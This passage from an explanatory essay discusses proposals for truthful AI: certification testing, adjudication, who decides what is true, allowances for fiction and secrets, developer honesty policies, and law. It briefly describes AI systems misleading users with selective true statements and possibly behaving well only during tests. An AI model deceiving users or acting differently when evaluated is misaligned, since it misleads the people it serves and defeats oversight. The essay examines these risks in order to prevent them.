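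This is a good argument for treating people and machines differently in practice, but it doesn't support the definition view. It relies on facts about laws, surveillance and rights, none of which affect how intelligent a machine is.

### Certifiers and adjudicators

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of body to apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would investigate its statements after someone complained. Either could be a government agency, a private company or something less centralised, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia.

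Certifiers would need to run a lot of tests. Suppose a system states a negligent falsehood in one conversation out of every 1,000. The chance of seeing none in 1,000 test conversations is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

and it takes about 3,000 conversations to reduce that to 5%. The test conversations also need to resemble real ones, or the system might behave well only during the test. Adjudicators don't have this problem because they deal with real conversations, but they can act only after a parent has already seen the wrong dose. Evans and colleagues think a combination may work best.

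### Who decides what is true?

The most obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what is true, and may decide badly or dishonestly. Evans and colleagues raise this themselves and compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government might appoint sympathetic judges, or evaluators might repeat an early mistake because other decisions depend on it.

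Evans and colleagues' main safeguard is to let AI systems say almost anything as long as they express enough doubt. A system could say that the Earth seems flat to it if it added that almost every scientist disagrees, or that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much if it mentioned that many people read the evidence differently. It would break the rules if it claimed to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist. Evans and colleagues also want evaluators to revise their judgements as evidence changes, and they suggest having several independent bodies so that no single group can control them all. But they admit that having more bodies also makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one.

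On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of Evans and colleagues objected that people also disagree about which questions are controversial, so evaluators would have to take sides just to decide which statements needed a warning. The reader also complained that fact-checkers choose how literally to take a politician's words. The reader said that PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, had taken a sweeping claim by Donald Trump literally and called it false, but had treated a similar claim by Joe Biden as an exaggeration.

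One person replied that evaluators could follow more precise rules, and that Trump's claim was somewhat worse because he had added "whatsoever". Someone else answered that Biden's "cannot" was, if anything, stronger. So even people trying to be precise disagreed about which of two short sentences was further from the truth.

A better reply in the same discussion was that critics should compare an institution's whole record with the alternatives, since any institution will get some cases wrong. Many of the questions people ask aren't controversial, and AI was still answering some of those falsely. This seems right for drug doses, where evaluators could do a lot of good without settling political arguments. It is less reassuring for questions on which experts change their minds. Evans and colleagues mention a public health agency that wanted its AI to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was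 airborne. Under strict rules, the agency might have decided that this was too risky.

### Stories, secrets and misleading truths

Some falsehoods are harmless or useful. Evans and colleagues think fiction is easy to allow, because a system can announce that it is about to tell a story. The announcement wouldn't normally cover a false claim made a week later. Role play can work the same way if the user knows the system is playing a part.

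Secrets are harder to handle, because a warning would defeat the purpose. If a caller asks an AI assistant whether its owner is ill, the assistant can refuse to answer, but it has to refuse when she is well too, or a refusal will reveal that she is ill. A few cases may need exceptions, and Evans and colleagues suggest that police might use an untruthful system undercover if a court allowed it. They also accept that a ban would rule out some well-meant falsehoods, such as praise for a bad haircut.

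A system can mislead people without stating anything false. It might describe a drug's benefits accurately and never mention the side effects. A rule against falsehoods could even encourage this, because a system that still gained by misleading people would have to do it without false statements, and people might trust it more if it were certified under that rule.

Evans and colleagues suggest that users can protect themselves by asking follow-up questions, which they call "truthfulness amplification". A user could ask whether spending a day researching the subject herself would greatly change her view. A system that had left out something important would have to reveal it, refuse to answer or state a clear falsehood. This could work well for a suspicious user, but a worried parent may not think to ask.

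### What developers had adopted by 2026

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks for more honesty than many people expect of each other. Claude shouldn't tell even a white lie, such as saying it loves a gift it dislikes. Anthropic wants this rule to work almost like the absolute limits on Claude's behaviour, though it isn't one of them.

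Anthropic uses "truthful" to mean that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues would call honest. Its rules are broader than theirs in other ways, since Claude should also express the right amount of confidence and avoid misleading people through true statements or selective emphasis. In the wrong-dose case, the lie would break these rules, and so would a guess presented as certain. An honest arithmetic mistake would not, although Evans and colleagues might still call it negligent.

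The rules apply only to sincere assertions. Claude may write a persuasive essay or play a character, because both sides know it isn't giving its own views. A business can give it another name and personality, but can't have it claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks. It is debatable whether this last rule would stop Claude from playing Turing's game. The interrogator sincerely wants to know which player is the machine, but she has agreed to a game in which the machine pretends to be human.

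OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. One of its principles is "Seek the truth together", under which models should be objective by default and shouldn't steer users towards their own agenda. OpenAI put a version of the Model Spec in the public domain with *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so other developers can adopt it. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule in that version and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline.

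The difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's may be smaller in practice than it sounds. OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of its guidelines, which sounds looser, but Anthropic also lets users ask Claude to play a role or even lie to them. Publishing a rule doesn't show that a model follows it. Only tests like MASK, which compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise, can begin to show that.

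### What the law requires

Evans and colleagues list existing laws against defamation, perjury, false advertising and fraud. These can apply when a person uses AI to deceive someone, but they fit less well when nobody intended the deception. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) ask whether developers already have a more general duty. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, a question-and-answer session about the 2021 paper, one respondent suggested that some regulation was plausible even without a campaign for it, for instance after AI deceived people in a new way.

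The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a duty of accuracy. Once the relevant rules take effect, developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, will have to make them appropriately accurate and tell the businesses that use them how accurate they are. A program that ranks job applicants can be inaccurate without stating anything, so this duty differs from a duty to be truthful in Evans and colleagues' sense. It depends mainly on what a system is for, so a simple statistical program and an AGI doing the same job would both have to meet it.

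None of these company rules or laws makes truthfulness a condition of being AGI. Anthropic comes closest when it says that honesty matters more as AI becomes more capable and influential. That is a reason to want capable machines to be honest, but Anthropic doesn't claim that dishonest ones are less capable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and its rule against lying is in a separate document, the Model Spec, so a model that lied could still meet the charter's definition.
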